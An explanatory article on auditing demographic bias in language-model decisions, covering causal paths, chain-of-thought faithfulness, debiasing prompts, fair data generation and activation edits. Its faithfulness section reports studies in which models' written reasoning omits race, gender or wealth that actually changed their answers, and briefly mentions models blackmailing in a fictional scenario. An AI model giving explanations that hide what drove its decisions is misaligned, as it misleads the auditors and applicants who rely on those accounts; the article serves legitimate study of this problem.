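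In hiring, the same neuron might respond to both women's names and career breaks. Suppose patching it closes 3 points of the gap between men's and women's résumé scores. Those 3 points combine a proxy path through the name with what might be a business-necessity path through the career break. An analyst could separate the two by making two edited copies of each woman's résumé, one with only the name changed and one with only the break removed, and patching in the neuron's value from each. If the first patch closed 0.5 points of the gap and the second closed 2.5, most of the neuron's effect would come from the career break. The company would still have to decide whether a career break should count against an applicant.

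## Does the model's written reasoning show which path it took?

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. An auditor who can't look inside the network may still be able to read this text, and if a name affects the decision by changing the reasoning, the text might show how. With $X$ for the name in the prompt, $W$ for the reasoning and $Y$ for the decision, there are two paths:

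$$X \to W \to Y, \qquad X \to Y.$$

The second path exists because the model still has the whole prompt available when it produces the answer.

Researchers call reasoning faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. In this diagram, faithful reasoning has to meet two requirements. The effect of the name has to pass through the reasoning, so the direct effect should be close to zero. The reasoning also has to include the name, or what it signals, as a reason whenever it affects the decision. Reasoning can meet the first requirement and fail the second. For example, a model might call Emily "experienced" and James "overqualified" based on the same résumé, and then use those descriptions to decide.

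### Measuring the two paths

To measure the direct effect, an auditor changes the name in the prompt and keeps the reasoning fixed. To measure the indirect effect, the auditor keeps the prompt fixed and replaces the reasoning with what the model wrote for the other name.

| Name in the prompt | Reasoning written for | Chance of an interview | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| James | James | 50% | |
| Emily | James | 52% | 2 points (direct) |
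| James | Emily | 58% | 8 points (indirect) |
| Emily | Emily | 60% | 10 points (total) |

As with neurons, the auditor can run the mixed cases, so they don't need the cross-world assumption. But they do need a model whose reasoning they can replace, and they should first remove names and pronouns from that reasoning, since a word like "she" would otherwise add a gender signal to James's prompt.

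A simpler test is to insert a sentence into the reasoning. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein and the other expected items appeared in over 99% of the lists. When the reasoning began with an instruction to avoid the expected item, it appeared in 7% to 44%, depending on the model and the reason given. This shows that reasoning can control an answer, but an explicit order to leave something out is much more direct than most reasoning.

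Editing a model's reasoning can also make that reasoning seem less important than it is. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to steer models away from blackmail in a fictional scenario. Inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern had little effect, and the reasoning that followed often didn't take them up or soon moved on. Sentences with similar meanings had much larger effects when the model had generated them itself at that point.

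Even a large indirect effect doesn't show that the stated reasons affected the answer. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is no", the model may copy that verdict regardless of how it was reached. Replacing the whole text would then change the answer even if nothing before the last line had influenced it.

### Comparing stated reasons with actual effects

Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem early, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They used questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. The questions they used ask which of two people fits a description, without giving enough information to decide. They added weak evidence about each person, such as what that person was doing. The models sometimes chose according to a stereotype and cited the weak evidence as the reason.

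Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give a similar example with GPT-3.5. Asked to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, the model chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the genders were swapped, it chose the 54-year-old woman in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

To test this more generally, Matton and colleagues compare two numbers for each concept in a question. One is the concept's causal effect. If $x$ is the original question and $x'$ is a copy with only that concept changed, the effect is

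$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x') \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over the possible changes. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and is zero if the answers don't change. The other number is how often the model's explanations cite the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across concepts.

On 30 of Turpin and colleagues' questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The uncertainty intervals overlap so much that these scores are weak evidence for any ranking. The results for individual concepts are more useful. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks which is incompetent. The men's wealth had by far the largest effect on GPT-4o's answers (0.64), but its explanations never cited wealth and always cited the men's tasks, which had almost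 no effect (0.03).

That omission did not necessarily hide a stereotype. GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" when the question mentioned the men's wealth, but often chose one of them when it didn't. Mentioning wealth seems to have made the model more cautious, probably because of safety training. GPT-3.5 scored a respectable 0.72 on the same question, although wealth clearly affected its answers and it almost never mentioned wealth in its explanations. An auditor concerned with one attribute should therefore look at the numbers for that attribute rather than the overall score.

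### Reasoning that leaves out race and sex

More recent models have the same problem in hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason, in a setting where it offered interviews to Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. They examined 63 résumés for which changing the demographic signal changed the decision, and race or gender never appeared as a factor in the model's reasoning. Some of these decisions might have changed after any small edit, but that wouldn't explain such a large difference in one direction.

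Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such effects. A language model suggests concepts that might matter, edits applications to add or remove each one, and checks whether the reasoning cites it. They count a concept as unmentioned if the reasoning cites it as a justification in at most 30% of the application pairs where the decision changed. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found unmentioned effects of gender, race and religion, mostly of 2 to 6 percentage points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4% of the changed decisions.

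Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics much more often. For one concept related to race, it mentioned race in 67.5% of its initial responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But a mention doesn't always mean the attribute affected the decision. Grok sometimes cited demographics in favour of a university applicant, while in loan decisions it called them irrelevant.

Training a model to reason doesn't reliably solve the problem. Arcuschin and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, mentioned the concepts tested in loan decisions about as often as its non-reasoning counterpart. But reasoning models seem better at reporting hints that researchers plant in a prompt. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hint in 0% to 59% of the answers the hint changed, depending on the kind of hint, compared with 0% to 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

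Which text the auditor reads also matters. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged planted hints in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its final answers, according to a rough keyword count. Explanations that a model gives afterwards can be even less reliable. When Hao and colleagues asked models why they had left out an item, the models cited the inserted reason in 1% to 18% of cases if it was hatred of humans, and in 14% to 71% if it sounded reasonable.

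### How an unmentioned attribute can work through the reasoning

An attribute that the reasoning never mentions may still affect the answer through the reasoning, not only by the direct path. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) show this for planted hints in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They told models that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, then kept only the cases where the reasoning seemed not to mention this. The reasoning still carried part of the hint's effect in all nine combinations of three small models and three sets of questions. However, their automatic judge was poor at detecting mentions, so some of these texts probably did refer to the hint.

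Macar and colleagues avoided that problem by choosing the texts by hand. For 40 questions, they took reasoning from a model that had seen a hint but didn't mention it, and added more and more of that reasoning to a prompt without the hint. The hinted answer usually became gradually more common as they added sentences. They call this "nudged reasoning" because the hint slightly biases many choices about which facts to bring up and whether to reconsider. For instance, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in the hinted reasoning.

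They found signs of the same process in Qwen3-8B's decisions about eight résumés for an IT job. The reasoning almost never mentioned race or gender, but it used different arguments for Black women and white men with the same résumé. On average, which kinds of sentence appeared in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions. This figure comes from a regression, not from swapping the texts, and the mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The sentences might also include verdicts such as "Therefore, the answer is no", which would predict the decision without explaining it.

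If changing only the name on a résumé changes how often the model gives overqualification as its reason for rejection, the difference is an effect of the name, as in the earlier example of the lender whose model assumed an income from the applicant's name. An auditor who relies on the written reasoning to decide which paths are acceptable might instead classify the effect as a business-necessity path.

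### Does reasoning increase bias?

Studies disagree about this, partly because they measure different things. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) found that reasoning models were more accurate on BBQ but often amplified stereotypes, especially when the question didn't give enough information. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared three models trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning with ordinary counterparts. All three reasoning models had higher bias scores on questions that lacked enough information, by 0.8 to 4.2 points, but two had lower scores when the question contained the answer. The models in each pair had different training, so the gaps in their scores may not come from the reasoning itself.

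By contrast, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that enabling reasoning reduced some models' bias on a test of implicit associations. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that reasoning made moral judgements more consistent across demographic groups in three of five frontier models and did not make them less consistent in the other two.

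Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, report the most striking increase. They had three open models predict income, reoffending or credit default from pairs of short profiles that differed only in the stated sex or race. Across 41,404 pairs, the two profiles got different answers in 1.7% of pairs without reasoning and 8.6% with it. Turning reasoning on removed 620 disagreements and created 3,508 new ones.

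Most of this increase may not be bias against either group. The new disagreements split fairly evenly, with 1,638 in one direction and 1,870 in the other. Pan and colleagues note that the models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling can't explain the result. But a tiny edit can still change the course of a long piece of reasoning, and they don't report a control with a neutral edit, like the paraphrases Yang and colleagues used with medical questions. In some cases, the baseline also had few disagreements because the model gave almost everyone the same prediction. Without reasoning, QwQ-32B predicted that neither version of the person would reoffend in 4,981 of 5,000 pairs.

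QwQ-32B's predictions with reasoning give better evidence of bias. With reasoning, the model predicted reoffending 3.7 percentage points more often when the profile was labeled "Non-White" than when it was labeled "White". Without reasoning, it did so 0.3 points less often. The reasoning may have created this gap, or it may have revealed a tendency that was hidden when the model answered "no" almost every time.

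The effect of reasoning can also depend on the rest of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks gave three commercial models a description of Meta's company culture and asked for a yes-or-no hiring decision. The models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Asking for reasoning first removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Auditors therefore need to test a model with the reasoning setting and instructions the employer will use. Even then, a change after turning reasoning on could come from the extra computation and not from the content of the text, as *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) notes.

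### What an auditor can conclude

There is a good argument for taking written reasoning seriously on hard tasks. A network can do only so much computation before it produces each token, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. Karvonen and Marks suggest, but don't test, that reasoning may be more faithful on such tasks than in résumé screening, where a model can easily produce a plausible justification for a decision it would have made anyway. Even if they are right, the argument applies only to the steps the task requires. A model could need written arithmetic to assess a loan and still choose more generous assumptions for some applicants than for others.

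If the reasoning mentions race, the model has that information available. This is particularly useful to know when the prompt doesn't state race, as when Grok described an applicant called Shanice as "likely underrepresented minority based on name". The mention gives the auditor a specific effect to test, but doesn't establish that race changed the decision, or in which direction. The auditor still has to change the signal of race and compare the decisions to find out.

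If the reasoning doesn't mention race, the auditor can conclude very little. Suppose race is equally likely to have affected a decision or not, and the model mentions race in 10% of the decisions that race affects and 2% of the others. A mention then raises the probability that race affected the decision from 50% to 83%, but the absence of a mention lowers it only to 48%. If the first rate were 90% instead of 10%, the absence of a mention would lower the probability to 9%. But the auditor could learn that rate only by changing race in many prompts to see which decisions it affects, and that test would measure the effect of race without relying on the written reasoning.

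## Can unfair paths be blocked while permitted ones are kept?

If an audit finds that an applicant's sex affects a model's output through a path the company can't defend, the company will want to block only that path. Researchers have tried to do this by changing the reasoning that leads to an answer, choosing which facts go into the prompt, or editing the model's activations.

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | What it can separate |
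|---|---|---|---|
| Front-door prompting | Sending prompts | The question affects the answer only through the written reasoning | No paths |
| Causally fair generation | Sending prompts, plus data on a real population | The causal diagram is right and the data fit the people of interest | Direct, indirect and spurious effects, and some paths through chosen mediators |
| Editing activations | The model's weights | A single direction in the activations carries the attribute | The attribute from other facts, but not permitted uses of it from forbidden ones |

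### Front-door prompting

Front-door adjustment estimates an effect when a confounder is hidden. Suppose a company wants to know how much a training course raises pay. Ambitious people are more likely to take the course and would earn more anyway, so a simple comparison exaggerates the effect. But suppose the course raises pay only by raising skill, and ambition affects skill only by getting people to take the course. Then nothing confounds the effect of the course on skill, and the analyst can estimate the effect of skill on pay by comparing people who made the same choice about the course. If the course adds 2 points of skill and each point adds $3,000 to pay, the analyst can conclude, without measuring ambition, that the course adds $6,000.

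Write $Q$ for the cause, $C$ for the mediator and $A$ for the outcome. The analyst first calculates the effect of $C$ on $A$, averaged over the values of $Q$ so that the hidden confounder can't distort it:

$$g(c) = \sum_{q} P(q)\, P(A \mid q, c).$$

The general formula then combines this with the effect of $Q$ on $C$:

$$P(A \mid do(Q)) = \sum_{c} g(c)\, P(c \mid Q).$$

*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* lists three conditions for using the formula: every causal path from $Q$ to $A$ must pass through $C$, nothing may confound $Q$ and $C$, and $Q$ must block any other link between $C$ and $A$. If the course also came with a certificate worth $4,000 a year regardless of skill, the formula would still give $6,000, although the true effect would be $10,000.

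Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering*, apply the formula to stereotyped answers. The cause is the question, the hidden confounder is the bias the model learned in pretraining, and the mediator is the model's written reasoning. They chose the reasoning because it comes between the question and the answer and anyone can read it.

They first have the model write two pieces of reasoning for each practice question, one leading to the right answer and one to the stereotyped answer. For a new question, they draw several answers with reasoning, and an algorithm sorts the reasoning into clusters of similar texts. The share of texts in each cluster estimates $P(c \mid Q)$. They then build a second prompt for each cluster, using practice examples whose stereotyped reasoning resembles the cluster's most typical text. Each example also includes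 the corrected reasoning. They draw several answers to each second prompt and weight them by the cluster's share.

In the worked example, a retiree and a high-school student are talking about starting fights, and the question is which of them is a risk-taker. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. Six of the first ten answers were the student.

| Reasoning in the cluster | Share | "Can't answer" after the second prompt |
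|---|---|---|
| The student may be likelier, but there is no evidence | 0.4 | 5 of 5 |
| Young people take more risks | 0.5 | 3 of 5 |
| Age guarantees nothing about either | 0.1 | 5 of 5 |

The weighted vote for "can't answer" is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.8$, and the student gets the other 0.2.

The method did well on BBQ, the test of social stereotypes that Turpin and colleagues also used. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions about age rose from 65.5% with a plain question to 99.0% with the method, whereas asking it to reason step by step lowered its accuracy to 52.0%. On StereoSet, a test that rewards sensible and unstereotyped completions, the method had the best combined score for all four models on both parts of the test. But Qwen3 32B's accuracy on questions about sexual orientation fell from 91.9% to 88.8% with the method.

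The comparison gives the new method an advantage because its prompts contain worked examples from the same benchmark and the simpler prompts don't. BBQ's questions follow templates, so an example can nearly reveal the answer. On one part of StereoSet, choosing the second-stage examples at random lowered the combined score from 86 to 80, so the choice of examples matters. Yang and colleagues don't report results for an ordinary majority vote with the same examples, which would be a useful control.

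### Does the reasoning carry the whole effect?

The full-mediation condition isn't credible for a language model, because a name in the question can also affect the answer directly. The third condition also fails, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so pretraining can bias both even when the question is held fixed. Zhao and colleagues accept that written reasoning can fail the standard conditions, and they adjust for other variables that affect it. But analysts can adjust only for variables they can observe, and they can't observe the bias from pretraining.

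More fundamentally, there is nothing to adjust for, because pretraining isn't a confounder when someone sends a question to a fixed model. In the worked example, 60% of the first ten answers chose the student, and a correct front-door estimate would also be about 60%. The method gives 20% because its second prompts include corrected reasoning, which steers the model away from the reasoning whose effect the formula is supposed to measure.

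The method may still be useful, as Li and colleagues' prompting strategies were, but the front-door formula doesn't explain why it works. The method can't separate the effect of an applicant's name from that of their experience, because both are part of the question. What it removes depends on which examples someone has labelled as stereotyped. It also takes a fair amount of computation, since the worked example needed 25 answers from the model to produce one final answer.

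### Choosing the facts outside the model

Okanović and colleagues take a different approach with causally fair generation, which produces fictional people such as the applicants for testing an employment service. It has five steps:

1. A classifier checks whether a request raises a fairness concern, and a language model lists the facts that the request supplies and those it asks for.
2. A statistical model, fitted to survey data, estimates how these facts go together in a real population.
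3. The system takes a causal diagram from a library or has a language model propose one.
4. The user chooses which effects to remove, and the system adjusts the population data accordingly.
5. The system draws values from the adjusted data and puts them in the prompt as fixed facts. The language model writes the story, and the system checks that it includes them.

The adjustment in the fourth step preserves ranks. For example, if a woman earns more than 70% of women with her education and working hours, the adjustment removes the direct effect of sex on her salary by giving her the salary at the same rank among men with the same education and hours.

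The user can also keep some paths by naming a business-necessity set, $B$. The system permits any path from the attribute to the outcome that passes through a variable in $B$. If $B$ contains only education, sex is allowed to affect salary through education, including when education affects salary through employment. The system still forbids the direct path from sex to salary and the path through employment alone.

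A set like this is enough to identify the permitted effects if it is backward closed:

$$\text{pa}(V) \cap \text{De}(X) \subseteq B \quad \text{for every } V \in B.$$

Here $\text{pa}(V)$ means the direct causes of $V$, and $\text{De}(X)$ means everything the attribute affects. So if a variable is in the set, any of its direct causes that sex affects must also be in the set. In the applicant example, education meets this condition, but employment alone does not, because sex affects education and education affects employment. If an analyst permitted only employment, education would be a recanting witness, because it would have to take a man's value on the forbidden path directly to salary and a woman's value on the permitted path through employment.

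An analyst who wants to permit employment can therefore add education to the set, but this also permits education's separate effect on salary. Otherwise, the system can use the assumption that everyone would keep the same rank if their sex were different. The effects can then be calculated, but nobody can check the assumption.

### Requests that reverse the causal order

A request follows the causal order if it supplies sex and age and asks for education, employment and salary. It reverses the order if it supplies those later facts and asks for the person's sex. The system handles both by first adjusting the population and then drawing the missing facts from it. In the reversed case, the sex it draws is only a prediction, because salary doesn't cause sex.

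Okanović and colleagues prove what happens when the system removes every causal effect of the attribute. Write $x_0$ for the reference group, $Z$ for the confounders, $Y$ for all the generated facts, and $P^*$ for the adjusted population. Then

$$P^*(y \mid x, z) = P(y \mid x_0, z), \qquad P^*(x \mid z, y) = P(x \mid z).$$

The first equation means that men and women of the same age have the same distribution of education, employment and salary. The second follows from Bayes' rule, since facts that no longer depend on sex carry no information about it. Suppose women are half of all 40-year-olds in a survey but only 30% of those earning over $100,000. The adjustment would raise the share of women among the system's 40-year-old high earners from 30%, as in the survey, to 50%.

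The theorem assumes that the diagram is correct and omits nothing important. It guarantees equality only among people with the same confounder values, so if a user supplies older men and younger women, their salaries can still differ because of age. If a user supplies a real woman's education and asks for the rest of her profile, that education may already reflect the effect of her sex, and the system would have to overwrite it to produce a fully adjusted person.

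### Results for generated populations

The tests used Qwen3-4B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, with the three surveys from the path-specific audits and one synthetic population. When the system removed all the effects, the 95% interval for the remaining disparity included zero in all 20 comparisons. This doesn't prove there was no disparity left, but for final outcomes such as salary and diabetes, in requests that followed the causal order, the average disparity also fell from 6.6 percentage points to 0.5. Each test used a single run, so the intervals don't show how much the results would vary between runs.

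The evidence on keeping permitted paths is weaker. It comes from the synthetic population, with salary as the outcome and education as the only permitted mediator. When the system removed all other paths, the average disparity in requests that followed the causal order fell from 9.3 points to 4.2, as would be expected if education still carried part of the effect. But when it removed only the forbidden indirect path, through employment alone, the indirect effect rose from 7.0 points to 7.3. It should have fallen, because in the population's published equations this path changes salary in the same direction as the paths through education. When the system removed only the direct effect, 2.3 of its 6.7 points remained, which the exception for education doesn't explain.

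The four models gave similar results because the system chose the important facts and the model only had to include them in a story. This bypasses the model's own associations without changing them, so the same model would show the same biases without the system. The model also invents any detail that the system leaves open. In one published story, the system specified an older woman with some college education, part-time work and a low salary, and the model made her a library assistant who enjoys gardening. One story can't show a bias, but the system doesn't control details like these.

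The method suits fictional populations better than real decisions. A company screening real applicants already has their résumés and wants a score for each. If the system drew that score from adjusted data, the language model would no longer make the decision.

The results also depend on the diagram, and language models don't always propose the expected one. Okanović and colleagues tested five models on 12 reference diagrams, giving the variables in five orders. GPT-6 Astra matched the reference in 51 of 60 attempts, and Gemma 4, the best of the open models, matched it in 36. Some of Astra's alternatives were reasonable. In a diagram about content moderation, where the protected attribute was the author's language, Astra sometimes made the message's content a confounder, whereas it is a mediator in the reference. Either could be right, depending on what "content" means, but the choice determines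 whether the effect counts as indirect or spurious.

### How realistic context brings bias back

Karvonen and Marks looked for a way to reduce bias in decisions about real résumés. They gave each of 111 information technology résumés names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman. Each prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder about the law to a long statement of principles.

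These instructions seemed to work in simple prompts, where the racial gaps of four open models were all close to zero. The gaps grew when the prompt included a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap in interview rates rose from about 2 percentage points to nearly 12. Any bias that such context produced favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

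The commercial models showed similar gaps after the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's page, which might otherwise have explained the direction. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps. Mistral still favoured candidates from historically Black colleges, by an average of 7.6 points, when the only signal of race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as Howard University's or Georgetown's, rather than a name.

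These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the gaps have changed over time. In Gao and colleagues' audit, OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white candidates by 2.12 points, its 2024 model favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model showed no racial gap. A 12-point gap may therefore be out of date. The more lasting finding is that a model can pass a simple test and still show a large bias with an employer's actual prompt.

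### Affine concept editing

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations. They ran each model on prompts from a separate synthetic dataset and averaged the activations for each group at each layer. The difference between the two averages, rescaled so that highly variable activations don't dominate, gives a direction $u$ of length 1. They took the midpoint between the groups along this direction, $b$, and changed every activation $v$ to

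$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u \rangle - b\big)\,u,$$

where $\langle v, u \rangle$ measures how far $v$ extends along $u$. Suppose this value averages 3 for white candidates and 1 for Black candidates. The edit sets it to 2 for everyone and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender, at every word and in every layer.

A simpler edit sets the value to zero, but zero may be far from anything the model normally computes. That edit made the Gemma 3 models stop giving valid answers.

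With the midpoint edit, the average gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Mistral's gap with Meta's description fell to 0.6 points and reversed to favour white candidates. The edit also worked when college affiliation was the only signal of race, even though the directions came from a dataset without résumés. This is good evidence that the directions capture something more general than a list of names.

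However, some gaps under individual instructions were larger than the averages. With Meta's description, the edited Gemma 3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one anti-bias instruction and men by 3.2 points under another. The average over all four instructions was only 0.7 points. Some of this variation could be chance, but an employer would use only one prompt.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 to 3.7 points, with the largest drop for Gemma 3 12B. With Meta's description, that model accepted 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both afterward. If the edit had removed only the effect of race, we would expect a rate near or between the original two, so it seems to have also made the model more lenient, which the gap between the two groups doesn't measure.

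### Does the edit remove permitted uses too?

In hiring, the edit separates some paths fairly well. It removes the signal of sex that comes from a name, pronoun or college but leaves the applicant's years of experience in the prompt, so a gap that comes from men's longer experience can remain. The separation depends on how well the direction isolates sex. If the direction also carried information about career breaks, for example, the edit would partly remove that too.

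An edit at every word and layer can't permit one use of sex and forbid another in the same answer. For example, a doctor might ask a model to interpret a patient's haemoglobin level and recommend pain relief. The model needs to know the patient's sex to interpret the level, because the normal range differs between men and women. But the doctor may want to prevent the model from taking women's pain less seriously when it recommends pain relief. The edit would affect both tasks. The small losses on MMLU aren't much reassurance, because few of its questions depend on a patient's sex.

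Karvonen and Marks say they aim to neutralise the attribute's influence on particular decisions, not to erase everything the model knows about race or gender. A developer could therefore switch the edit on for hiring and off for medicine. If a single task involves both permitted and forbidden uses of the attribute, the developer would have to find a narrower component that carries only the forbidden use, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to do that.

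The edit also covers only the attributes someone has chosen. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that models favour female and Black candidates but penalise disabled ones. It also found that alignment training shifts the internal representation of disability towards lower hiring odds, and the representations of gender and race towards higher odds. Editing only race and gender could leave the penalty for disability in place.

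Even for a chosen attribute, changing a model's output doesn't necessarily remove the information from its activations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) edited Llama 2 7B's activations to switch the gender of the person in a text. Adding a direction to the activations made the model prefer words for the new gender in 92.6% of cases, but a probe could still recover the original gender 99.3% of the time. The paper's own method reduced this to 63.3%, compared with 78.1% for unedited activations. It also made a probe 6.7 points less accurate at identifying the person's profession. Removing more of the attribute may therefore remove more of the information an employer is allowed to use.

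### What does blocking a path cost in accuracy?

To measure the cost of blocking a path, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, compare the best predictor that blocks it with the best predictor that doesn't. If $\hat{Y}^S$ is the best predictor with the effects in $S$ removed, and $L$ measures its error, the cost of going from $S$ to a larger set $S'$ is

$$E[L(\hat{Y}^{S'}, Y)] - E[L(\hat{Y}^{S}, Y)].$$

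The predictor must also keep the permitted effects at their original size, so that it can't make up for a blocked path by strengthening a permitted one.

Take the earlier linear model with unbroken years of employment as the only mediator:

$$M = 2X + \varepsilon_M, \qquad Y = X + 1.5M + \varepsilon_Y.$$

Suppose half the applicants are men and $\varepsilon_M$ has a variance of 1. If we use linear predictors and measure accuracy by average squared error, the losses in accuracy are as follows.

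| Effects removed | Gap between men and women | Increase in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| Direct | 3 | 0.25 |
| Indirect | 1 | 4.5 |
| Both | 0 | 6.25 |

Removing the indirect effect increases the error much more because unbroken years also help to distinguish between applicants of the same sex. The increase also depends on the order of removal. Removing the direct effect adds 0.25 to the error if it is removed first and 1.75 if it is removed second. Plečko and Bareinboim average over all possible orders, which gives 1 for the direct effect and 5.25 for the indirect effect in this example. They then divide the reduction in the gap by the increase in error. The gap shrinks by 1 point per unit of added error on the direct path and by about 0.57 points on the indirect path.

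The company could also close the gap by comparing each applicant's unbroken years with the average for their own sex, which would raise the error by 4 instead of 6.25. But a man would then score 3 points less than a woman with the same number of unbroken years, so the company would have closed the gap by creating a direct effect of sex on the score.

When Plečko and Bareinboim predicted salaries in 2018 US census data, removing the indirect effect reduced accuracy the most, and removing the direct effect narrowed the gap the most relative to the accuracy lost. The pattern was different for reoffending in Broward County, which they analyzed in an earlier version of the paper. There, removing the indirect effect of race lowered performance by about 12% on a standard measure of how well a predictor ranks people by risk. Removing the spurious effect lowered it by about 6%, and removing the direct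 effect barely changed it. The disparity fell by 5 points without the indirect effect and by 3 without the spurious one, so removing the spurious effect lost slightly less performance for each point.

Other researchers have found little or no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Plečko and Bareinboim explain that such studies often test equalized odds, which a perfect predictor always satisfies. But if sex affects salaries, a perfect predictor of salary can't satisfy a ban on the effects of sex.

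For the same reason, a loss of accuracy isn't always a problem. If employers underpay women, a tool that reproduces the underpayment will predict past salaries more accurately than one that doesn't, but an employer setting new salaries shouldn't want that kind of accuracy. The loss matters more when the tool predicts something the employer legitimately needs to know, such as how well an applicant will do the job.

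These losses come from ordinary predictors trained on tabular data, not from language models. Karvonen and Marks had no record of how well their candidates would have performed, so they couldn't tell whether the edited models chose better or worse employees. An employer with performance records for past hires could have the model score those hires' original résumés with and without the edit, then check which scores predict performance better. That test would cover only people the employer hired, and their performance ratings might be biased.
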